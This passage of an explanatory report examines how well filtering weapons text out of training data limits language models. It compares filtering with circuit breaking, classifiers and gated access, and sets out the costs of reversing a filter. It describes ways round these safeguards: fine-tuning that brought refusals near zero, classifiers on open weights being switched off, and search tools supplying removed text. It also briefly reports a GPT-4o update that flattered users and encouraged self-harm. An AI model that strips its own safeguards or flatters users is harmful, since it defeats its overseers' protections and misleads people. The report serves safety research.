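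These classifiers did not initially cover nuclear weapons either. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, they targeted only biological weapons, according to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic built its nuclear classifier with the NNSA as a separate project.

Wei limited his conclusion to chemistry and biology, and noted that the balance could be quite different for subjects with little legitimate use. Only some nuclear weapons literature fits that description. Detailed weapon design has few civilian uses, so removing only that text would affect ordinary users very little. Text about enrichment and reprocessing is harder to remove without harm, because the nuclear power industry depends on the same knowledge.

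His point about narrow filters could also apply, since a nuclear filter would leave in place the ordinary science that the Livermore physicists drew on. Some people who discussed Wei's post suggested that capable models in general might infer what a filter had removed. Others replied that there was no experimental evidence for this. The Nth Country Experiment is at least a human precedent for such inference in the nuclear case.

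### Replies to Wei

Wei gave no data. A *Deep Ignorance* co-author, writing in a personal capacity, welcomed his account but thought people should see more evidence before changing their minds about filtering. The co-author asked whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or a multi-stage filter, and whether it had tested its models with textbook-style questions or realistic tasks. It was also unclear how much related legitimate knowledge the models had lost, and whether Anthropic had run all of these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

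Another question was what Anthropic used to replace the documents it removed. The co-author's team had found that replacing flagged documents with extra general biology removed most of the damage to harmless biology knowledge. Chen and colleagues instead drew replacements from a larger pool of text, which keeps the amount of training equal but may not restore the subject the filter thinned out. Some of the overlap that worried Wei might therefore come from how a developer refills the corpus. The *Deep Ignorance* team reported strong results from filtering in biology, though with much smaller models than the ones Anthropic sells.

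Wei's prediction about tools also drew criticism because he offered no measurements to support it. It is still the more convincing of his two objections, because none of the replies disputed that a model with an open search tool could find the documents that a filter had kept out of its training.

Anthropic's system cards, which describe a model's training and safety tests, do not make clear whether the company filters weapons text out of its training data. The card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, mentions data filtering "including deduplication and classification", and the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 uses almost identical wording. "Classification" could include a weapons filter or refer only to removing low-quality text.

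Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" for a different reason. A filtered model has one fixed set of abilities, so a developer who wanted a second version for vetted virologists would have to train another model, which would be prohibitively expensive for the largest systems. The *Deep Ignorance* co-author had suggested a cheaper method, in which the developer trains one filtered model and then trains a copy of it further on the removed text for registered users. Anthropic proposes confining the knowledge to removable parts of a single model, but it has not used this method in any Claude model.

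In practice, Anthropic is closer to Wei's position. Its *System Card* (September 2026) covers one model released in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that prevent it from carrying out certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

### Whether good monitoring makes a filter redundant

Some readers of Wei's post took his point about tools further. They argued that even if a filter left nothing dangerous in the weights and did no harm to legitimate knowledge, a user could still ask the model to search for the missing material and reason from what it finds. To stop this, the developer needs either a model that reliably declines or a monitor that reliably catches the conversation. Either one could also stop harmful answers from memory, so the developer would not need the filter.

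The argument assumes the monitor works "reliably", meaning that it is always running and never misses anything. Real monitors fall short of that.

If an attacker gets past a hosted model's monitor, a filtered model can provide less from memory. The benefit is slight when the model has open search, as in the worked example. But with the filter, the missing material must come from text the user supplies or from the search tool, where the developer can restrict and record it.

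Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without a monitor and use everything it learned. If weapons text was filtered out of the training data, the thief must supply it by connecting a search tool or fine-tuning the model on it. This is a modest obstacle for documents that are easy to find online. It is a bigger one for documents that a government has withdrawn but that survive in old copies of the web, because an unfiltered model may have learned them from such a copy. In its safeguards report, Anthropic lists theft of the weights as one way someone might get help with a weapon, but considers it unlikely given the company's security.

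Monitoring can also fail by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarised a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with the company's models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the classifiers and the logging, so Anthropic had to work out what had happened from the raw transcripts.

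One of the company's models then searched the transcripts and flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the lapse increased real-world risk, but said that the discovery made it think other, unknown problems of this kind were more likely.

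A filter would have kept working for those eleven months, because its effect is in the weights and no setting can turn it off. But it would not have been a strong backup. If it performed like the one Chen and colleagues tested, the contractors would still have been using a model with about two-thirds of its above-chance score on the harmful questions. Filters are also slow to correct. Anthropic says it can often adjust a classifier within one to ten days of discovering a weakness, but a developer whose filter missed some documents has to wait for the next model or try to remove the knowledge from the current one.

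## The Deep Ignorance experiment: filtered models given the missing text

Wei gave no measurements to support his prediction that search tools would weaken a filter, but some already existed. In *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology text out of a training corpus, trained models on the rest from scratch, and then put the missing information into the models' prompts. The researchers came from the University of Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models. Theirs is probably the most direct public test of how much a data filter achieves when a model can read what the filter removed, though it covered only biology and not nuclear weapons.

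### How the filter worked

The researchers took their definition of dangerous biology from WMDP, whose creators had collected 24,453 scientific papers on the topics of its biology questions. The language model Llama 3.3 70B picked out technical terms from about 15,000 of these papers, then checked that each term suggested a biological risk on its own. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances were in the WMDP papers rather than in general biology papers. This produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

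Any document with two or more of these terms went on to a classifier, a small model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. The blocklist check took almost no computing and cleared about 92% of documents, so the classifier ran only on the rest. The pipeline added less than 1% to the computing needed to train a model.

On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist alone caught 98% of the documents on the target subjects, but more than half of the documents it flagged were about something else. The sample of terms in the paper includes "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", which appear in plenty of harmless medical writing. The researchers accepted these errors because they preferred removing too much to missing something.

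Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from about 410 million English-language web documents. The last 50 billion mixed more web text with academic papers, encyclopedia articles and instruction-following examples, because a final stage of richer text tends to improve a model's abilities. The researchers then compared an unfiltered model with two main kinds of filtered model:

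- The strong filter used the blocklist alone and removed everything it flagged, which came to 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final one.
- The weak filter treated the main stage in the same way but let the classifier review flagged documents in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%. The researchers filled the gap with documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared, so that the model still saw a similar amount of science.

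All the models were trained on the same number of tokens and had the same design, so differences in their scores should come from the filter. The computing contract for all the training runs cost $476,000, which helps explain why so few groups outside the large companies have tried this.

Copying the method for nuclear weapons would require a labelled collection of nuclear papers to draw the terms from and train the classifier on. WMDP does not include one.

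### Testing what the models had learned

Before testing the models with WMDP's biology questions, O'Brien and colleagues checked whether a model could answer them without knowing any biology. People who write multiple-choice tests often give the answer away, for example by making it longer than the wrong options. Someone who always picked the longest option would score 46% on this test, against 25% for random guessing. Three openly available models that were given only the four options, without the question, got between 50% and 55% right. Memorised answers don't explain at least one of these scores, because that model's reported training data ended before WMDP came out.

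The researchers therefore removed the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868. They also made a version that never showed the model the options together. They put each answer after the question in turn, measured the probability the model gave it, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. This version has 1,076 questions because some of the originals, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, make no sense in this form.

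| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All WMDP biology questions (1,273) | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Guessable questions (405) | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| Remaining questions (868) | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Options hidden (1,076) | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

With the answer options hidden, the strongly filtered model scored at chance. On the 868 questions, both filtered models scored about nine points above chance and about nine points below the unfiltered model. Random variation could move a score on that many questions by a point or two, so filtering clearly lowered scores, but it is unclear whether the two filters differed in effect.

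The filters removed about half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance on the 868 questions, and between 84% and all of it with the options hidden. Anthropic's headline figure, measured the same way, was a third. The comparison is rough because the models, corpora and questions all differed.

O'Brien and colleagues wrote in a blog post about the study that the best filters brought WMDP scores down to near random chance. That is fair for the results with the options hidden but generous for multiple choice, where scores stayed nine points above chance. Those nine points could reflect real knowledge, learned from documents the filter missed or from ordinary biology. Some could also come from guessing, since the researchers removed only the questions that all three models had guessed.

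The filtered models might also have scored lower because the filter removed exam-style text, leaving them unfamiliar with the format. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 more multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the 868 questions, so the gap did not close.

The researchers were surprised that filtering out around a tenth of the data did so little damage to general knowledge, and they came to think that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. Wei expected an effective filter to make models much less useful to scientists. Both views may be right, because *Deep Ignorance* tested harmless biology with school and college questions, which would not show whether a model had become less useful to a working virologist.

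Other researchers had found that filtering does not reliably prevent toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in only a small part of the corpus, whereas a model needs no particular knowledge to be offensive. Details of weapon design are probably that kind of knowledge, but the physics behind them is not, since thousands of textbooks and lecture notes repeat it.

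### The open-book test

The researchers then tested whether a filtered model could use dangerous information it was given. They took the abstracts of 1,000 of the WMDP papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. Each question had to have one correct answer that an expert would already know. It also had to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Each model answered the questions twice, once from memory and once with the abstract in its prompt.

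Answering from memory, the filtered models scored close to chance. With the abstract in the prompt, they scored much higher, a little below the unfiltered model. For short passages with a clear answer, this supports the earlier worked example's assumption that a filtered model can use whatever its search tool finds.

The remaining gap may be important. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that a model does best when it can combine knowledge in its weights with information in its prompt. If so, filtering still weakens the model even after it has read the passage. This test measured that effect poorly because Claude wrote the questions to be trivial for anyone with the abstract. Harder questions that depend on knowledge the abstract assumes would probably give the unfiltered model a larger advantage.

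The main result probably holds for better models. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model had passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions, skipped the instruction training that turns a language model into a usable assistant, and acknowledged that their models were weaker than other open models of similar size. If models this limited can pick an answer out of an abstract, stronger ones should be able to as well. The closed-book result is less likely to hold, because a larger model learns more from each document the filter misses and from related subjects. The studies described earlier disagree about how well filters work on larger models.

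The researchers' idea of giving only trusted users access to sensitive databases depends on this result, because the filtered model must be able to use what it reads.

### Circuit breaking

Unlike filtering, circuit breaking could stop a model from using harmful text supplied in the prompt. The developer adds small trainable components to several layers of a finished model, six of the 32 in this study, and trains them on two collections of text. On harmless text, the components learn not to change the model's activations, which are the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text. On harmful text, they learn to push the activations in a direction unrelated to the original one, so that later layers can no longer recover what the text meant. The components respond this way whether the harmful content comes from an abstract in the prompt or from what the model learned in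 training.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried a version of circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, in which they disturbed the model's activations to bring out hidden knowledge and then trained the model not to use it. With either version added, the filtered models did poorly on the open-book questions even though the text they were given contained the answer. On closed-book tests, circuit breaking by itself did about as well as filtering, slightly better on multiple choice and slightly worse when the options were hidden.

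Circuit breaking is easy for other people to remove. Its effect quickly disappeared when the researchers trained the protected models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, which contained no dangerous biology. The filtered models' scores did not change. No model they tested resisted someone who could both fine-tune it and supply the missing text. Circuit breaking therefore suits a developer that keeps the weights to itself, while filtering is more durable once the weights are public.

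Circuit breaking would also make mistakes about nuclear subjects more harmful. If a filter wrongly removes an article on reactor safety, the model can still read it when a user pastes it in, but if circuit breaking wrongly covers reactor safety, the model will struggle with the article even then and be less useful to engineers and historians. A developer can reduce the problem by choosing the harmless collection carefully, but this requires the same difficult distinction between weapons text and closely related text.

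The researchers also tried teaching the filtered models false biology. Claude rewrote the WMDP papers with errors, subtle in one version and blatant in the other, and the researchers mixed the rewritten papers into the final stage of training. They hoped that a model with false beliefs would be harder to correct later. The experiment failed, and the false text often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better, and that errors introduced one document at a time do not add up to a consistent false belief.

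### What the open-book test leaves out

O'Brien and colleagues compared their open-book test to a search tool with perfect retrieval, one that always returns the right passage and nothing noisy, misleading or contradictory. Real searches can fail. For example, researchers needed time to track down the only surviving copies of some Los Alamos reports that disappeared in 2001. When a search fails, only an unfiltered model can still use what it learned about the subject in training. The filter therefore probably protects more in practice than the open-book scores suggest, especially for obscure documents.

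The test also did not require the models to judge whether a source was reliable, because every abstract came from a published scientific paper and contained the answer. Some of the open literature on weapons is guesswork by people who had no access to the facts, so a reader has to decide which accounts to believe. A filtered model has less knowledge to check these accounts against, which is another way a filter could help, although a model with good general physics could still catch many errors.

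Each question depended on a single abstract, and reading one abstract correctly is much easier than connecting thirty reports. In the *Progressive* case, Judge Warren worried that someone would draw scattered facts together, and the secret part of the Livermore physicists' bibliography was the selection of documents, not the documents themselves. The test does not show whether a filtered model could connect reports in this way, and models this small would probably have failed even without filtering.

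The results may also not carry over to nuclear weapons, because a nuclear filter may remove less ability than a biology filter of the same quality. Most of WMDP's biology questions ask about experimental findings, such as which change makes a virus behave in a certain way. Nobody could work these out from general principles, so a model that has not read about them must guess. Much of nuclear physics is calculation from published data and textbook theory, so a capable model can more easily infer what a filter removed.

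The training corpus was in English, and the blocklist appears to be too, judging from the printed sample. Scientists have written about nuclear physics in Russian, French, Chinese and many other languages, so a developer with a multilingual corpus would need a filter that works in all of them.

The researchers did not test whether a person using one of these models could accomplish anything, which matters for their argument about search.

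### Does a model add anything to a search tool?

In a footnote to the August 2025 version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little where people could search for themselves, which is a reason not to worry too much about the open-book result. The 2026 version, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, drops this footnote from the main text. Conference papers have page limits, so the omission is not evidence that they changed their minds.

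The argument uses the right baseline. A model that only passes on search results gives almost no uplift beyond the search itself.

The same reasoning applies to an unfiltered model. If anyone can find a fact by searching, a model that recites it from memory adds little, and removing the fact from the training data prevents little harm. A developer who accepts the footnote should expect most of the filter's benefit to come from removing information that is hard to find, such as a withdrawn document or a conclusion that requires reading hundreds of pages.

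A developer might instead reject the footnote because a model does more than fetch documents. Filtering then protects against more, since an unfiltered model can teach the material better than a filtered one. But the open-book result also becomes more worrying, since a filtered model can do much of the same teaching once it has the text.

How much a model adds depends on how a person's time is split between finding documents and using them. Suppose, for illustration, that a novice spends one hour in five finding documents and the other four understanding them and fitting them together. The footnote covers only the first hour. A model might help in the other four by explaining, translating and synthesizing.

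The best evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns explanation, and it goes against the footnote. The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues describes virology troubleshooting that a search engine can't do, since it can return a protocol but can't work out why someone's attempt failed. The recent study of stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon is even closer to the footnote's comparison, because it found a substantial gain over internet access alone.

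Earlier studies had less clear results. None of this evidence can show how much a filter would have changed the result, because a model that helps a novice may be recalling its training data, explaining what the novice already found, or both. A filter can reduce only the help that comes from recall.

The case for translation is weaker because readers can already use free translation services, and a fair baseline should include them. The Iraqi archive of 2006 was mostly in Arabic, so a search engine alone would have been little use to most readers. A language model can translate such a page and answer questions about it in the same conversation, but its main advantage over a translation service is a better reading of technical passages. None of the studies discussed here measured how much that helps a novice.

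The Livermore experiment is still the most relevant nuclear evidence on synthesis. A search tool would have saved the physicists some time finding publications, but most of their work was presumably deciding which ones mattered and what followed from them. A model that could do a large part of that work would help much more than a search tool. Models of the kind O'Brien and colleagues trained could not do this. Current models are far better, but the only evidence here on how well they do it with nuclear literature is indirect.

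The footnote's argument is most convincing for people who already have expertise. A state with its own physicists and translators can interpret its documents without a model, so a model's explanations are a convenience. Novices gain the most from explanations, so the argument is least convincing for them. They are also unlikely to obtain fissile material, but that limits the risk from any model, filtered or not, so it does not support the footnote.

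To separate these effects, researchers could give the same harmless substitute task to three groups of novices, one with a search tool, one with a search tool and a filtered model, and one with a search tool and an unfiltered model. The difference between the first two groups would measure how much a model helps by reading and explaining, and the difference between the last two would measure how much filtering reduces that help. O'Brien and colleagues have released matching pairs of models, but these are probably too weak to help a novice with anything difficult, so somebody would have to pay to train a larger pair.

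O'Brien and colleagues presented the open-book result as a reason to combine filtering with other safeguards, and called for methods that stop a model from reasoning about a dangerous subject as well as from recalling it. In a later post on *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien wrote that his work on the topic had demonstrated the risks and included calls to action, but that he could have made the point more clearly. He hoped to write a fuller account as a case study in how researchers can avoid well-intentioned safety work that does more harm than good.

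## Filtered models that anyone can download

O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to use filtering alongside other safeguards. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of most of the other safeguards, so it relies more on the filter. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models whose training data it had filtered for CBRN text.

### What OpenAI disclosed

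OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two text-only models. The larger has about 117 billion parameters, most of them stored at about four bits each, so it fits on one data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller needs 16 gigabytes, which many personal computers have. Training the larger model took 2.1 million processor-hours on Nvidia H100s. The licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute both.

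OpenAI mentions the filter twice in the card, once to say that it reused GPT-4o's filters and once to say that it removed "certain harmful data" on CBRN subjects. It does not say how much text it removed, how it defined harmful content, or how the model would have performed without the filter.

OpenAI did not report testing gpt-oss's nuclear knowledge. It tested the model on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, which are the areas tracked by its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether a model's abilities are dangerous. Anyone can download gpt-oss and ask it about nuclear subjects, but they couldn't tell how much the filter had achieved without an otherwise identical model trained without the filter.

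Both models are poor at recalling obscure facts anyway. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the larger model got 16.8% right from memory and the smaller one 6.7%. OpenAI expected this, since small models hold less knowledge, and noted that looking things up helps. It trained both models to browse the web and published sample software for running the browsing tool. Someone using gpt-oss to explore the open nuclear literature would probably get most of the details through search even if OpenAI had filtered nothing.

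### Safeguards that need a host

When a company hosts a model, the search program runs on the company's servers, so the company can restrict it. When someone downloads gpt-oss, the search program runs on their own machine. They can choose the search engine or have the program read a folder of saved documents instead, and they could delete any list of blocked sites.

An output classifier has the same weakness. A developer can publish one with the weights, and a business that wants to avoid harmful answers may well use it. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that anyone with the model can trivially turn such a filter off. Companies that host open-weight models can add classifiers and search restrictions for their customers, but a customer who objects can run a copy elsewhere.

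In some biology tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI let the model browse the web but blocked sites where it might find the answers, and checked the transcripts for cheating. This was a sensible way to measure the model's ability, but people who download the model can still read the blocked sites.

A developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, so if the filter missed something, those copies keep the mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged self-harm. After outsiders found the problem, OpenAI could go back to the previous version because it hosted the model. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from one website.

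### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous someone else could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model further to comply with harmful requests and to do better at biology while using a web browser. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. Refusal training therefore gives little protection against a capable attacker who has downloaded the model.

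Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level for biology, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an earlier open-weight model, with browsing. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do with existing open models. They had not given the rival models the same extra training, so the real difference was probably smaller.

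Most of the gains in biology came from removing refusals, which lets the model give answers it could already produce, and from browsing, which supplies text it may never have seen in training. Neither adds the filtered knowledge to the weights.

The same kind of attack achieved much less in cybersecurity. The model rarely refused those tasks to begin with. It did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing helped in only 4%. Most of its failures came from poor planning and tool use. Search seems to help most when the model lacks facts, as in much of biology. Nuclear weapons work requires both facts and long chains of calculation, so neither result is a reliable guide to it.

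The study offers little information about the CBRN filter itself. OpenAI had also roughly halved several collections of biology text in the training data. To see whether halving them mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but whose biology data had not been cut this way. The two models did about equally well in biology.

Casper and colleagues cite the study as a case where filtering was ineffective. The comparison doesn't support a claim that strong, because a model can often learn a fact from half as many documents, which is different from removing every document that contains it. A fair test of the CBRN filter would need a second copy of gpt-oss trained without the filter.

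Wallace and colleagues did not try to reverse the filter by training the model on the removed documents, which they acknowledged might have made it even more capable. Several other groups have since measured how much text or money it takes to restore removed knowledge, though only in much smaller models.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown measures

The most impressive figure for filtering comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi of Anthropic and Stanford and Alec Radford, an independent researcher. They filtered out medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

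Most filters remove whole documents. Rathi and Radford's classifier marks individual tokens, and the model is then either not trained to predict them or sees a blank in their place. If a gardening article mentions a drug, the filter removes only those few words. It also catches short medical passages in documents that a document filter would keep. For the same loss of medical ability, it reduced biology ability less than removing whole documents did.

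To describe the effect, they calculated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to do equally well

For Rathi and Radford's largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document removal. Both figures were larger for larger models. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so computing grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. By that rule, the largest model with medical tokens removed was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model with 21 million parameters. With documents removed, it matched one with about 330 million. They trained no model as small as 21 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure appears to rest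 on extending a trend line.

How little medicine a filtered model knows when its training ends doesn't show how hard it would be to teach it medicine afterwards. To measure that difficulty, Rathi and Radford trained the filtered models further on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. They compared them with a model that had learned medicine and then undergone RMU, a method for making a finished model forget a subject. To catch up, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much text as the RMU model, and the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much.

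By this second measure, token removal is about nine times better than document removal, compared with more than 200 times by the first. The advantage is probably smaller because fine-tuning starts with a model that already knows English, chemistry and biology, and the medical papers supply what it is missing in concentrated form. A nuclear filter would probably have the same problem, because it would leave ordinary physics in the training data.

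### The price of putting the knowledge back

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) quantified this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford, SecureBio and elsewhere, studied protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, much as a chatbot learns from words. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

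The filter lowered performance on viral proteins more in larger models, but it hardly changed performance on other proteins. The gap on viral proteins grew because the unfiltered models improved much more with size. Their score for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest, while the filtered models' score rose by 0.071.

Further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The cost rose with model size, and the researchers think it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. They trained only one model of each kind and did not count the cost of finding suitable data, since most protein data is public.

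Maiwald and colleagues also estimated the cost of reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter. O'Brien and colleagues had needed up to 305 million tokens of further training before their filtered model matched the unfiltered one. Based on the computing time they reported, one such run would take about ten hours on a single processor and cost about $50. Maiwald and colleagues cautiously put the cost at under $100, assuming someone already has the right text and the skill to use it.

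Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make filtering harder to undo. While training a model on filtered text, they paused at regular intervals to make it worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. They then measured how much medical text it took for the model to predict held-out medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about a billion parameters, a model trained with document filtering needed 0.10 million tokens and one trained with token filtering needed 0.23 million. A model with the extra suppression needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as with document filtering alone.

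| Study | Subject removed | Largest model (parameters) | Durability compared with another safeguard | What it took to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Dangerous biology | 6.9 billion | About 10 times that of defences added after training | Up to 305 million tokens, about $50 |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | 1.5 times (documents) or 13 times (tokens) that of RMU | Not priced |
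| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1 billion | 20 times that of document filtering, with suppression added | 2.09 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Not compared | $47 to $79 |

In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues say that removing harmful examples from the training data prevents adversarial fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. This comparison helps developers choose which safeguard to build. But people can undo the later defences with very little further training, and ten times that amount is still small.

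In absolute terms, the 2.09 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's result are a small amount of text. At about three words for every four tokens, they come to around 1.6 million words, or perhaps 16 long books. Document filtering alone failed after further training on about 75,000 words, less than one such book. The model's original training used about 20 billion tokens, so even the stronger defence failed after about one ten-thousandth of that amount.

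These figures probably underestimate what it takes to restore useful knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the model could predict medical papers as well as its unfiltered counterpart. Some of that improvement must come from adapting to how medical papers are written, because nobody could learn medicine from a single book. When the experiment ended, their suppressed model still did worse on medical exam questions than the model that had only been filtered, which suggests that the added resistance applied to more than style.

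Nobody has published the cost of restoring filtered knowledge in a model as capable as gpt-oss-120b. Existing results conflict on whether larger models are harder to restore. Larger protein models took more text to restore, but Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models took slightly less as they grew, and Rathi and Radford's took a smaller share of the original training. If restoring a much larger model took a hundred times as much computing as restoring the *Deep Ignorance* model, it would cost about $5,000, a tiny part of the budget that Wallace and colleagues gave their hypothetical attacker. By comparison, the 2.1 million processor hours used to train gpt-oss-120b would cost about $8.4 million at the rate that Maiwald and colleagues used.

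### When the missing text is public

Besides computing power, someone who wanted to reverse a nuclear filter would need the removed documents and enough skill to train a model. Many of the documents are public, but they are scattered, and some survive only as old scans or in other languages. A person would first have to find them and decide which were worth using, as the Livermore physicists did.

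This gives developers a reason to be careful about what they publish. A full list of the documents a filter removed would save anyone trying to undo the filtering much of the work of finding and selecting them. But the filter's size, its error rates and the computing it used would help outsiders judge it and help an attacker very little. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often leave out even this kind of information.

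A filter also has to withstand the most capable person who wants to defeat it, because if one skilled team restores the missing knowledge and publishes the result, people without that skill can download it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models specifically to disable safeguards. Websites that host models can take down harmful versions, as Bengio and colleagues suggest, but people who have already downloaded them keep their copies.

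Most users wouldn't need to retrain a filtered model, since it can use a passage placed in its prompt, as the open-book test found in biology. Retraining is worthwhile mainly for someone who wants the model to know a whole body of literature at once, because it might then connect facts from many documents better than by reading them a few at a time. Rathi and Radford, Maiwald and colleagues, and Glarou and Jaggi all measured recall or prediction, so their experiments do not settle how much retraining would help with this.

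Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may need to control who can obtain a model or the data needed to retrain it. Restricting data suits their subject, because their models learned little about a family of viruses without data on that family. If other kinds of model behave the same way, restricting new data could make a filter last much longer. This approach suits nuclear documents poorly because they have been public for decades. It could work better for information that a government has never released, although a developer would have no such text to filter.

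A nuclear filter on a downloadable model mostly affects people who run the model unmodified and without search. They get a model that knows less about weapons. The filter also slows down anyone who wants a model that knows the whole literature without searching for it, but nobody has measured by how much for nuclear text.

### Other developers in 2026

The safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, wrote guidance for open-weight releases called *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). They call filtering one of the most durable defences available, because a user cannot reactivate an ability the model never learned. They also warn that search tools get round it, and advise developers to combine it with other measures.

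Their guidance emphasizes how a developer releases a model. Z.AI was worried about harmful uses of GLM-5.3, so it first gave the model to vetted security partners, who tested it in controlled settings. It then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave the company time to find problems while it could still restrict search and monitor conversations. Those controls did not apply to anyone who downloaded the weights.

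The framework also has red lines, outcomes so serious that a developer should suspend a release to prevent them. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI, but not nuclear weapons.

Some filters don't target weapons. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers filtered out sexual content and unnecessary personal data, and planned to add filters for "individual harms" in future. A developer can therefore truthfully claim to filter harmful content without removing any weapons text. Maiwald and colleagues describe filtering for dangerous abilities as widespread, and cite Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 as examples. The developers of the open biology models Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out certain viral data, but Maiwald and colleagues report that another team improved some of Evo 2's risky abilities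 by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes.

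## Weapons knowledge that can be switched on for some users

Filtering gives every user the same model, trained without the removed documents, whether they are a reactor engineer, a historian of the arms race or someone who wants a bomb. Training a separate version for each group of specialists would cost too much, so researchers have proposed cheaper ways to vary a model's knowledge by user. A developer could confine a subject to removable parameters, train a copy of a filtered model further, or give a filtered model access to a restricted library.

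### Confining a subject to removable parameters

In ordinary training, the model predicts the next token of a passage, and the training program then calculates how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. These adjustments follow what engineers call gradients. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, control which parameters may change, a method they call selective gradient masking. The developer reserves a few parameters in every layer for the restricted subject, and sorts the training text into three groups:

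- For text on the restricted subject, the model predicts with all its parameters, but the program discards every adjustment except those to the reserved ones.
- For text that is clearly about something else, the program switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- For text that nobody has confidently labelled, training proceeds as usual.

When training ends, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which removes most of what the model learned about the subject. A copy saved beforehand still has the knowledge, so one training run produces a version for the public and a version for trusted users.

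The main advantage over filtering is that the method tolerates mistakes in labelling. Once labelled text has made the reserved parameters good at a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly adjusts the same parameters. Shilov and colleagues tested this with a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the restricted subject. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it:

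leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

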